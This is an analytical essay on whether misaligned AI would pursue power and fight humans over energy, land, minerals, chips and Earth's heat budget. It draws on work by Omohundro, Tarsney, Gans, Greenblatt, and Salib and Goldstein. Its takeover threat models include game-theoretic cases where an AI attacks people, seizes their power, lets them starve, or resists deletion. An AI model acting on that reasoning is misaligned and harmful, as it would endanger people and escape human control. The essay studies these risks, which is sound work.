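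Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and chances of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position extends that range in every direction, any agent that maximizes its expected score and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose that position, and will even accept some risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range this way, though Tarsney admits this is an idealization, since few real resources help with everything.

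Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and there may then be no answer to which option brings more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others equally likely. Another kind lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers to rule that disaster out, because its chance of a good result is then 100% instead of five-sixths. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's chance, because it gets a half instead of a third. We can't predict which power an agent will choose without knowing which outcomes it wants.

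The prediction is stronger when an AI could gain more power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal, so Tarsney expects an AI with a good chance of near-total power to be tempted to seek it, unless it would have to give up a great deal to try or its prospects are already excellent. In a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power, the argument gives much less reason to expect an AI to seek more. This is a problem for forecasts about AI of roughly human ability, which would probably exist in such a world.

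### Whether an AI needs an evolved drive

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubt that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. They think people compete for status and territory because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that an AI, having no such ancestors, would lack the drive unless somebody built it in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares count Pinker among those who see no reason to expect AI to work against human values or get around safeguards.

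Omohundro's argument doesn't require an AI to enjoy power. A program can beat every human at chess without any interest in ruling them, and science fiction often gives machines a desire for conquest. But an AI could take resources that people need without wanting to dominate them. If a company buys a power station to run its smelter, local households have to find their electricity elsewhere, even if the company has no wish to control them.

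Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, thinks AI could develop the missing drive anyway. In a May 2023 BBC interview, reported by Taylor (2023), he described a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, he expects AI systems to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, and to see people as obstacles. He openly disagrees with LeCun and puts the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, which is a personal judgment rather than a calculated figure.

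Hinton also worries about competition among AIs. If several of them try to preserve themselves, the ones that gain control of more computers can become more capable and crowd out the rest, which would start something like evolution. Dan Hendrycks has made a fuller argument of this kind. Natural selection can happen without genes or sex, as long as there is variation, some way for traits to pass to later copies, and traits that affect how many copies there will be. He argues that AI development meets these conditions, because AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies under pressure from competitors keep whatever performs best.

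Even a rare trait can spread this way, without anyone designing agents to have it or even noticing it. Suppose 1% of AI agents spend some of their earnings on more computing power. If their number grows by 20% a month while the number of other agents grows by 10%, they will be half of all agents after about 53 months.

The example assumes that resource-seeking agents multiply faster, but for now people decide which agents to copy. Selection by people can make agents tamer, as thousands of years of breeding did with cattle. If customers drop AI systems that run up large bills or ignore instructions, selection favors restraint. It would favor resource-seeking if owners rewarded AIs for expanding their business with little supervision, or if AIs paid for their own copies. Selection could therefore produce a competitive AI without biological evolution, but this doesn't show that commercial pressure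 will.

### Why an AI might hold itself back

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans accepts the premises of the paperclip story but concludes that it ends peacefully. He starts from an economy without property rights, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that makes paperclips begins with no strength but can use resources to become stronger. As long as each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it owns everything.

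Gans then assumes that an AI can become stronger only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialized in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem that people have with it, because its helper would be stronger than it is and have a different goal. The helper could take all its resources and leave it making no paperclips, so it does better to leave the helper switched off and make a modest number. It can still use research AIs, which have no means of seizing anything. It has to trade for anything else it needs, so its existence leaves people no worse off.

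Gans discusses two ways this reasoning could fail. An AI might be better than people at giving its helpers the right goals, or it might improve itself directly without losing its own goals, though he leaves open whether an AI could do this. His result also depends on the helper being certain to betray its maker. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips alone, a million with a loyal helper, and none if the helper betrays it. If it wants the highest expected number of paperclips, it should create the helper whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in 10,000. People have switched on capable AI systems without fully trusting them, and an AI might do the same.

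### Goals with a point of enough

How large a gamble an AI would take to gain resources depends on whether there is a point beyond which more resources no longer help its goal. Suppose an AI can use 10 data centers and could try to seize 90 more from people, but would lose everything if it failed. The table compares four goals, and its last column gives the highest risk of failure at which the attempt is still worthwhile.

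| What the AI wants | Value of 10 data centers | Value of 100 | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As much as possible, every data center counting equally** | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| **As much as possible, each further one counting for less** | 0.50 | 0.91 | 45% |
| **To finish a task that needs about 10** | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.09% |
| **To finish a task that needs 20** | 0 | 1 | Anything short of certain failure |

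The first two goals are *insatiable*, because more data centers always serve them, but they lead to quite different behavior. In the second row, the value of *x* data centers is *x*/(*x* + 10), which keeps rising but can never exceed 1, so the AI is much less willing to risk what it has. If an attack were as likely to fail as to succeed, this AI would stay peaceful, while the AI in the first row would attack.

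An AI that needs 10 data centers and has them is about a thousand times more cautious than the one in the first row, but it still has a small reason to want more. Bostrom argues that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be certain that it had counted correctly, and might use ever more resources to check. In the table, the extra data centers raise the AI's confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%. That gain isn't worth a one in a thousand risk, but it would be worth taking if there were no risk. So a limited goal protects people well when they can fight back, but much less when they can't.

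An AI with a limited goal could also start a conflict if it has too few resources to reach that goal. An AI that needs 20 data centers and has 10 gains nothing by staying peaceful, so it has a motive to fight even if it will probably lose. People could remove that motive by giving it 10 more, but this would do little to satisfy the AI in the first row.

Designers might therefore prefer an AI that accepts any plan good enough to meet a fixed standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who trace this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, doubt that it alone would make the AI safe. The AI might meet the standard by building a second, more powerful AI with an unlimited version of the goal.

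### From wanting resources to taking them from people

An AI that wants more resources may not want the ones people have, but one with an insatiable goal would gather energy on Earth as well as in space, unless taking it from people used up more resources than it gained. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AI would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that richer sources elsewhere would not be enough to keep such an AI from using Earth's. A square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, almost 3 kilowatt-hours, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about ten times that much energy.

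That answer is right within their model, where the agent can wait as long as it likes. An AI that had a deadline, or started with only a few machines, would go first to whatever source gave the best return. A power station with guards and a repair crew that might walk out could be a low priority. Easier sources elsewhere would then give people more time, though an AI that never had enough would eventually turn to the power station.

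In the same model, the agent also trades with people for as long as that brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect trade to bring in more only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The agents' goals matter too. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who like the same toppings but would each give way to any other suggestion. Each of them has complete power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

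## Which inputs humans and AI would both need

Even an AI that always wanted more resources would have little reason to fight people if it had no use for what they need to survive. Computers don't eat, drink or breathe. They could run on an airless moon if they had power, shielding from radiation and a way to get rid of heat.

### The case for different needs

In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said he expects AIs to realize that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere" but in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. An AI civilization would then expand to places where humans cannot follow.

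In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Gans asks why a superintelligent AI would fight for a prize as small as Earth. It might not know yet which of Earth's resources it would need, so it would have a reason to keep the planet intact. Gans allows that it might still control people in some other way.

There is also a version of this argument from ecology. In 1934 the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with the same food, and one species died out. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi draws the usual lesson that two species cannot share the same scarce resource forever, but can coexist if they live on different ones. Neanderthals needed the same things as our ancestors and died out, while chimpanzees survive in forests where few people want to live. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*,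 which also draws on evolutionary biology, concludes that a misaligned AGI would be more likely to cooperate with people or avoid them than to subjugate or kill them.

The argument is right about food, since no AI will need a wheat harvest for itself. But it compares an AI with a human body, and people use far more than their bodies need. A body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Humanity uses roughly 25 times as much energy for purposes such as heating homes, moving vehicles and making steel, based on the world total in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). An AI could use most of that energy too.

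An AI could also want things it didn't care about for their own sake. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people live above ground but dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal. They also grow silage, which they can't eat, to feed cattle. Similarly, an AI interested only in mathematics would still need electricity and copper.

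### Where the needs overlap

The table compares the main inputs and shows which of them are rival.

| Input | What people use it for | What an AI would use it for | Substitutes | Is it rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food and oxygen** | Staying alive | Nothing | None | No |
| **Electricity** | Homes, industry, transport | Running computers and building more of them | New power stations, more efficient chips | Yes, until new supply arrives |
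| **Land** | Crops, homes, wildlife | Solar panels, data centers, mines | Deserts, rooftops, space | Yes, where both want the same site |
| **Fresh water** | Drinking, farming, industry | Cooling, making chips | Air cooling, treated wastewater | Yes, in dry places, but often avoidable |
| **Minerals** | Wiring, vehicles, buildings | Power equipment, chips, robots | Recycling, other materials, asteroids | Yes, because new mines take many years |
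| **Chips** | Phones, cars, medical equipment | Computing and memory | More chip factories | Yes, until new factories open |
| **Earth's capacity to shed heat** | A climate they can live in | Getting rid of waste heat | Moving industry into space | Yes, and it is very hard to expand |

Humans and AI would compete for most of these inputs only for a time or in certain places. A city that is short of electricity can build another power station, but it may have to wait years for the turbines. So how fast AI's use of an input grows can matter as much as the total it uses.

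### What AI uses today

Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects their share to reach about 3% by 2030. That would be around 950 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than Japan uses now. These figures include ordinary computing, such as email and video. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030.

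Data centers' electricity use is still a modest burden for the world as a whole. They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that total electricity use will grow by more than four times that amount between 2025 and 2027. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reported that factories, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main reasons for growth in 2025.

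The burden is heavier where data centers cluster. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, and for more than half in Japan. Studies cited by Fortune projected that wholesale electricity prices would rise by 6% to 29%. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover power lines and other costs. If wholesale electricity makes up $60 of a $150 monthly bill, the bill would rise by about $4 to $17.

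Better technology has not reduced data centers' total electricity use so far. The energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the energy industry, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. But more people are using AI, often for tasks that take more energy, and data centers' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025.

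The most severe shortage at the moment is of memory chips. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). In the same report, IDC forecasts that the average price of a smartphone will rise by about 29% in 2026, and that shipments of phones and of personal computers will each fall by about 14%. It also expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. People don't need memory chips to survive, but AI's demand for the chips still leaves those who can no longer afford a phone worse off.

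Power equipment is also scarce. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks that slow the building of data centers. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* that such equipment, rather than chips, accounts for most of AI's effect on demand for minerals. A mining executive quoted in Digital Watch's *Geopolitics of Materials* expects demand for copper to exceed supply by 30% by 2035 because of electrification, the shift to cleaner energy, and computing. He said a company can build a data center in one to three years, but a new mine takes 10 to 20.

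Water is a smaller problem globally than local protests might suggest. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. If every data center had cooled itself only by evaporating fresh water in 2025, they would have used about 0.7 cubic kilometers. The world withdraws roughly 4,000 cubic kilometers a year, mostly for farming. But a single one-gigawatt data center cooled this way would evaporate 36 million liters a day, as much as 120,000 people use at home if each uses 300 liters. In a dry valley, that could leave less water for farms unless the owner paid for another kind of cooling. Power stations and chip factories also use water, so the total is larger.

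In all of these cases the buyers are companies, so for now the competition is among humans. We can learn from it what the hardware needs, but not what an AI with its own goals would do. Such an AI would presumably run on similar hardware, at least at first.

### Panels and crops

Land is the clearest example of an input that humans and AI would both need, because crops and solar panels both require sunlight. A hectare of sunny farmland might produce 6 tonnes of wheat a year, enough calories for about 22 people. The same hectare covered with efficient solar panels would supply about 400 kilowatts on average, enough to run a few hundred of today's AI chips.

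There is currently plenty of land for both people and AI. Solar panels supplying all 950 terawatt-hours expected in 2030 would cover about 2,700 square kilometers at the same efficiency, roughly the area of Luxembourg. Only an enormous expansion would bring them into serious competition for it.

Bardi thinks they would end up in separate regions even then, much as grass survives above the treeline, where trees can't grow and shade it out. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and worse in rainforests, monsoon regions and the far north. Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. AI would take the deserts and then move most of its industry into space, leaving much of the Earth's surface to humans.

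The comparison with a treeline is only partly reassuring, because a solar panel still produces some electricity under clouds, whereas trees can't grow above the treeline. Clouds would therefore protect a region only as long as the AI had somewhere better to put its panels, or had as much energy as it wanted. In Bardi's forecast, humans would also lose a competition with AI for minerals. He expects AI to mine whatever minerals people have left, after which a smaller human population might have to live mostly by farming and by recycling the ruins of the present civilization.

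*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a 2026 analysis of how fast an economy run by AI and robots could grow, estimates the materials needed for a very large expansion of solar power. Panels and power lines supplying 18 terawatts, close to humanity's present energy use, would take 16 million of the 980 million tonnes of copper in known reserves. At 1,000 terawatts, they would take 884 million tonnes of copper and twice the known reserves of tin. Covering all land with panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts but take more than three times as much copper as geologists think exists in usable deposits. These limits are flexible because designers could replace some materials with others. People and an AI economy would both need copper, though energy use could grow fiftyfold before copper ran short.

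### Heat that people cannot live with

The least familiar input in the table is the planet's ability to get rid of heat. All the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat raises the temperature until the planet sheds as much as it receives. Balbi and Lingam use this to calculate the warming:

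Δ*T* / *T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1.

Here *T*₀ is Earth's average temperature without the extra heat (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), *Q* is the extra heat per square meter of Earth's surface, *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square meter), and *A* is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3). Humanity's energy use now produces 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Each additional watt per square meter would warm the planet by about 0.3 °C.

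Balbi and Lingam treat 6 °C of warming as a dangerous threshold because some models suggest that rapid warming of that size could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. By their formula, reaching that threshold would take about 20 watts per square meter, or 500 times today's energy use. At the 2% annual growth typical of the industrial era, energy use would take more than 300 years to increase that much. An AI economy that doubled its energy use every month would take nine months, because a 500-fold increase is about nine doublings.

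The simple formula leaves out feedbacks that would probably make the warming worse. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam find that ideal panels would cause about 30% as much extra heating as other sources for the same power, though real panels would cause more. Even ideal panels would delay the problem by less than two doublings of energy use.

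The difference between human and machine bodies makes the problem of heat worse. An AI that can work in temperatures that would kill a person has much less reason to keep the climate mild. It would have some reason to limit warming, since hot surroundings make computers harder to cool, but its limit might be far too high for humans. Similarly, an AI that doesn't need food or oxygen wouldn't compete with humans for them, but it also wouldn't need to protect them for its own sake.

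Heat could also affect who would start a conflict. An AI that overheated the planet by expanding its industry would not have tried to disable or destroy anyone. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks humans would be unlikely to let this expansion kill them without fighting back, unless they had lost all their power almost at once. If they bombed the factories, humans would have started the conflict, and the cause would be a resource.

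### Whether space removes the conflict

An AI could find plenty of energy and raw materials in space. A solar panel above the atmosphere gets 1,360 watts per square meter without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. The Moon and the asteroids contain metals, and heat released in space does not warm the Earth. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Issues Chilling 'Earth Deadline'*, Musk expects the economic center of AI to move to space within 30 to 36 months. His company SpaceX sells rocket launches, so he has an interest in people believing this.

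The strongest argument that space removes the conflict is that an AI could surround the Sun with solar panels and still spare Earth by leaving a gap in them. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose almost no energy by leaving the gap.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do it. The businessman Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his wealth is about $77. He wouldn't miss $77, but he won't give it to you for that reason alone. He would have to want to, and if he did, he could afford it even if he were far less rich. Likewise, an AI that didn't care about people at all would be slightly better off without the gap, however large the solar system is.

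This reply shows that abundance alone wouldn't protect people from an AI with insatiable goals, but not that an AI would close the gap. It would do that only if it had no reason at all to leave the gap open, and leaving it open is such a small sacrifice that even a very weak reason would be enough.

An AI might value the Sun's matter more than its light. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years of Earth, and that the computing power theoretically available from matter depends on the energy in its mass. An AI that wanted to take the Sun apart could not spare Earth just by letting some sunlight through. It would have to leave the Sun burning or supply light and warmth some other way. Keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth, so an AI that cared slightly about human survival might still destroy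 everything else.

### Why Earth matters most at the beginning

The figure of one part in two billion applies to an AI that has already built panels around the Sun. To build the first machines it sent into space, an AI would need factories, mines and power stations on the ground, so even one that meant to leave would first compete with people for what is on Earth.

Suppose an AI has *x* terawatts of its own in space and could try to seize the 20 terawatts that humanity uses, but would lose everything if it failed. If it values every terawatt equally, trying is worthwhile when the risk of failure is below 20/(*x* + 20).

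| Power the AI already has | How much more it would have after seizing humanity's | Highest risk of failure it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terawatt | 2,000% | 95% |
| 20 terawatts | 100% | 50% |
| 2,000 terawatts | 1% | 1% |
| 200,000 terawatts | 0.01% | 0.01% |

An AI would be most tempted to fight for Earth's resources when it is weakest, but people would then have their best chance of winning, so the early stage is not certain to end in a fight. As the AI's industry in space grows, it has less to gain from Earth but also less risk of losing a war. This growth reduces the danger only if the gain from fighting shrinks faster than the risk of losing.

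How long the early stage would last depends on how quickly machines could build more machines. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes an expansion in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed entirely by robots, and finally builds things with very small machines. The amount of physical labor might eventually double in days or weeks, but the expansion would start slowly, and in its first stage the AI would depend on the people doing the work.

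*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* estimates that an economy using today's solar technology, with robots in place of workers, could double in about 17 months at the fastest. With very thin panels that last only a year, the energy supply could double in about 16 days, even counting factories and construction delays. It would take a little more than eight doublings to get from humanity's present energy use to what solar panels on all land could supply. If materials allowed it, that would take about 12 years at the slower pace and four and a half months at the faster one. These rates are upper limits, and making robots and chips could take much longer than making panels. But if anything like the faster pace is possible, an AI could need more land for panels than the deserts provide before people had agreed on where it should stop.

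### How much an AI would have to care

An AI that had won control could spare people by slowing its expansion enough to keep the Earth livable. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. If the AI valued human survival even a billionth as much as everything else it wanted, it would do better to wait.

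Greenblatt says such slight concern would not be enough in some circumstances, such as when the AI is impatient. If an AI values a result 1% less for each month it has to wait, it loses about 1% of everything by waiting a month, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to make a deal with people.

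An AI would also lose more by sparing humanity if it were racing another AI. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every month, and they divide the solar system in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will be half as big as its rival from then on and will get a third of the solar system instead of half. The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing that both would pause, but each would have to trust the other to do it.

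Greenblatt guesses that an AI that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because of its own preferences or because other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward it. He puts the chance that a slight motive would fail to protect people at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AI would have the motive and that it would be enough. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10% to 15%, which would lower the 70% to about 10% if the other estimate stayed the same. Neither person's estimate rests on much evidence. They disagree about what an AI would want, though they agree about how much it would give up by sparing people.

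Greenblatt's estimates also separate deaths over resources from deaths in the fight for control. On average, he expects industrial expansion after a takeover to kill about 30% of people. Where it doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill around 25%, because killing people might make it easier to win. Having enough resources in space would not prevent deaths from the takeover itself.

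An AI that doesn't care about people could also leave them alone because fighting is risky. If Earth would add only a billionth to its resources, the AI would do better to avoid any war it had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing completely. But the people it left alone might build a second AI strong enough to challenge it, and it might think the chance of that is also more than one in a billion. It would then have a reason to disable humanity even if it never needed anything on Earth.

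## Whether rights and trade would keep the peace

An AI might fight people because they could delete it or because it wants resources that the law reserves for them. Both reasons depend partly on rules that people could change. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights that would make peace worth more to an AI than war. Their proposal helps test the claim that human conduct drives the conflict. If better rules would remove the AI's reason to fight, the old rules were a large part of the cause; otherwise, the cause lies in the AI's goals and power.

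### A right not to be deleted

The simplest legal change would forbid owners to delete an AI, and perhaps to alter its goals without its consent. The owner could still make the AI work on the owner's projects all day. A company might also keep an old AI but give nearly all the computers it ran on to a replacement, which Salib and Goldstein compare to starving the old one.

In the original game, an AI that held back while people attacked got nothing. Under the new law, people's hostile option is to exploit the AI, and the AI can either attack or obey.

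| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000 each | AI 5000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1500, humans 3500 | 3000 each |

People do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. They get 1000 instead of nothing if it attacks, and 3500 instead of 3000 if it obeys. An AI that expects exploitation gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys. Both sides do better than they would in a war.

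This peace depends on people treating the AI badly. If they grew kinder and left it alone, the AI could get 5000 by attacking instead of 3000 by obeying. The right makes the AI less afraid of people, but doesn't reduce what it could gain by defeating people who are not prepared to fight.

The result also depends heavily on the numbers. In effect, the right transfers to the AI part of the 5000 that people would have gained by destroying it. The AI must receive more than 1000, or it would rather fight, and people must keep more than 3000, or they would rather leave the AI alone. A transfer of 1500 meets both conditions.

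Suppose attacking does a little more damage, so a lone attacker gets only 3999. Then no transfer works, because if the AI receives more than 1000, people keep less than 2999. With a transfer of 1500, for instance, people would keep 2499 and would prefer to leave an obedient AI alone, but an AI left alone would do better to attack. With the other payoffs unchanged, the right can keep the peace only if a lone attacker gets more than 4000, and nobody knows the real figure.

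Even with favorable payoffs, Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would keep their promise. The right takes from people whatever it gives the AI, so they would always be tempted to cancel it, especially if they saw AI growing stronger. An AI that expected this would have the same reason to attack as before. As evidence, Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is legal and common although animals can suffer, and that many consumers will pay little to prevent that suffering.

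### Contracts, property and lawsuits

Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights that could benefit both sides. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed them, as corporations already can. Corporations show that courts can deal with parties that are not human. They are weaker evidence that giving AIs these rights would be safe, because corporations act through people, whom the state can imprison.

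Each of these rights depends on the others. An AI without property rights could not keep what it earned, and if people were free to destroy it, their offers would amount to threats. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took everything its victims owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

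A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the war might leave no court in which the victim could sue. Salib and Goldstein instead have in mind ordinary deals, such as an AI providing a new vaccine in return for computing time. At present, an AI's owner can forbid such a deal.

Without enforceable contracts, even a simple sale can fail. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs for a buyer and a seller who cannot go to court:

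| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3 each | Buyer 0, seller 5 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | Buyer 5, seller 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the other does, the buyer gains by not paying and the seller gains by not delivering. So they do not trade, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get by trading. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but it is small enough for a court to solve. Salib and Goldstein assume that a court makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages and legal costs, so that each side gets 2 when only one performs. Each side then does best by keeping the bargain.

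Each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5000 to the attacker but ends all trade. If the two sides keep trading, each will have earned 5001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

War remains possible because the game has become a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if both keep the peace, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The more valuable trade is, the less confident each side needs to be that the other will be peaceful. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 20,000, a 7% chance that the other side will be peaceful is enough.

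### Whether trade is worth more than victory

These calculations leave out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If an AI values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3000 to it, less than the 5000 it would get from victory. The rate of trade therefore matters. An AI that values rewards 5% less for each year of waiting would need at least 84 trades a year, worth more than 250 in total. That may be easy to achieve, since Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements. But they chose the payoffs of 3 and 5000 for illustration, and a larger prize for victory would require more trade.

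The game also sets an attacker's total payoff at 5000, however much it has already earned. An AI would more likely keep its earnings and add the gains from war to them. It would then compare those gains only with the value of future trades, so a long history of profitable trade would not deter it. If it expected to need people for only another 1,000 trades, worth 3000 in total, it would attack now to gain 5000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that the peaceful result requires a game with no fixed last round.

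A more serious problem is that victory has a fixed value in the game, while trade can go on creating wealth forever. An AI that won could use the captured power stations and factories, so victory would keep creating wealth too. Trade is better for the AI only if it would gain more from trading with people than from taking their resources, after allowing for what a war would destroy.

Among humans, trade seems to make violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. The experiment is the best evidence that trade was the cause, because it randomly assigned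 who could trade, but it measured votes, not violence. All of these traders were human, so neither side was about to outgrow its need for the other.

### Trading with an AI that is better at everything

Economists usually argue that people could still sell their work to an AI that does every job better than they do, because people would have a *comparative advantage* in some jobs. Having a comparative advantage in a task means giving up less of other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose an AI and a human worker can each solve engineering problems or repair computers.

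| | Problems solved per hour | Repairs per hour | Problems left unsolved for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Human worker** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both solving problems and making repairs. But if it does the 20 repairs it needs each day itself, it spends two hours in which it could have solved 200 problems. If it gives the worker 100 solved problems in exchange for the repairs, it is 100 problems better off. The worker spends 10 hours on the repairs and receives 100 solutions, when she could have found only 10 herself in that time. Any exchange rate between half a problem and 10 problems per repair leaves both better off.

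A more capable AI might have even more reason to trade. If it could solve 1,000 problems an hour but was no faster at repairs, each repair would take time in which it could have solved 100 problems instead of 10.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argues on these grounds that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better. The argument requires a limit on AI that does not apply equally to people. Computing power is such a limit, because nobody needs AI chips to stay alive. But people do need energy, and Smith warns that if more energy could simply be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people to run more AI. Horses could still pull carts after motor vehicles arrived, but their owners found better uses for the land and labor needed to keep them.

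The repair example shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI's computers draw 20 kilowatts and the worker uses 60 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly the world average per person, counting everything from heating to the making of the goods she buys. With trade, the AI can solve 2,400 problems a day and has 2,300 left after paying her. If it took her energy instead, and had spare chips to use it, it would gain three hours of computing a day. After spending two hours on the repairs itself, it would have 25 hours left, enough to solve 2,500 problems. Taking her energy would then be better for the AI than trading, before counting any losses from a fight.

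If the AI had no spare chips, it would gain nothing from the worker's energy and would do better to trade with her. The same is true if its computers drew 100 kilowatts, because her energy would run them for only 36 minutes. More efficient computers could therefore make the worker less safe, since her energy would be worth more to the AI.

Salib and Goldstein accept this exception. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors, after which it would be short of chips instead. But an AI with an insatiable goal could use the new energy to make more chips until energy was scarce again.

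Smith gives two reasons for optimism. Chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy, and the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed the need for laws to keep data centers from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. But his argument assumes that humans own the AI, and one of his worries is that AI might demand ownership of its own means of production. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would allow that ownership. Taxing or limiting data centers could be much harder if they belong to an AI that can fight back than if they belong to a company.

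People could also lose their energy supply without being attacked. Smith points out that farms take most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. An AI with property rights could similarly outbid households for electricity while obeying every law. If people then seized the AI's power stations to survive, they would have started a conflict over a resource.

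Other critics doubt that comparative advantage would help people much even before that point. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. In the repair example, the worker might receive only slightly more than half a problem per repair, which might not be enough to live on. In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader argued that if AI could replace people using fewer physical resources, their comparative advantage would exist only in theory, because it would make more sense to use the resources that kept them alive for more AI labor instead.

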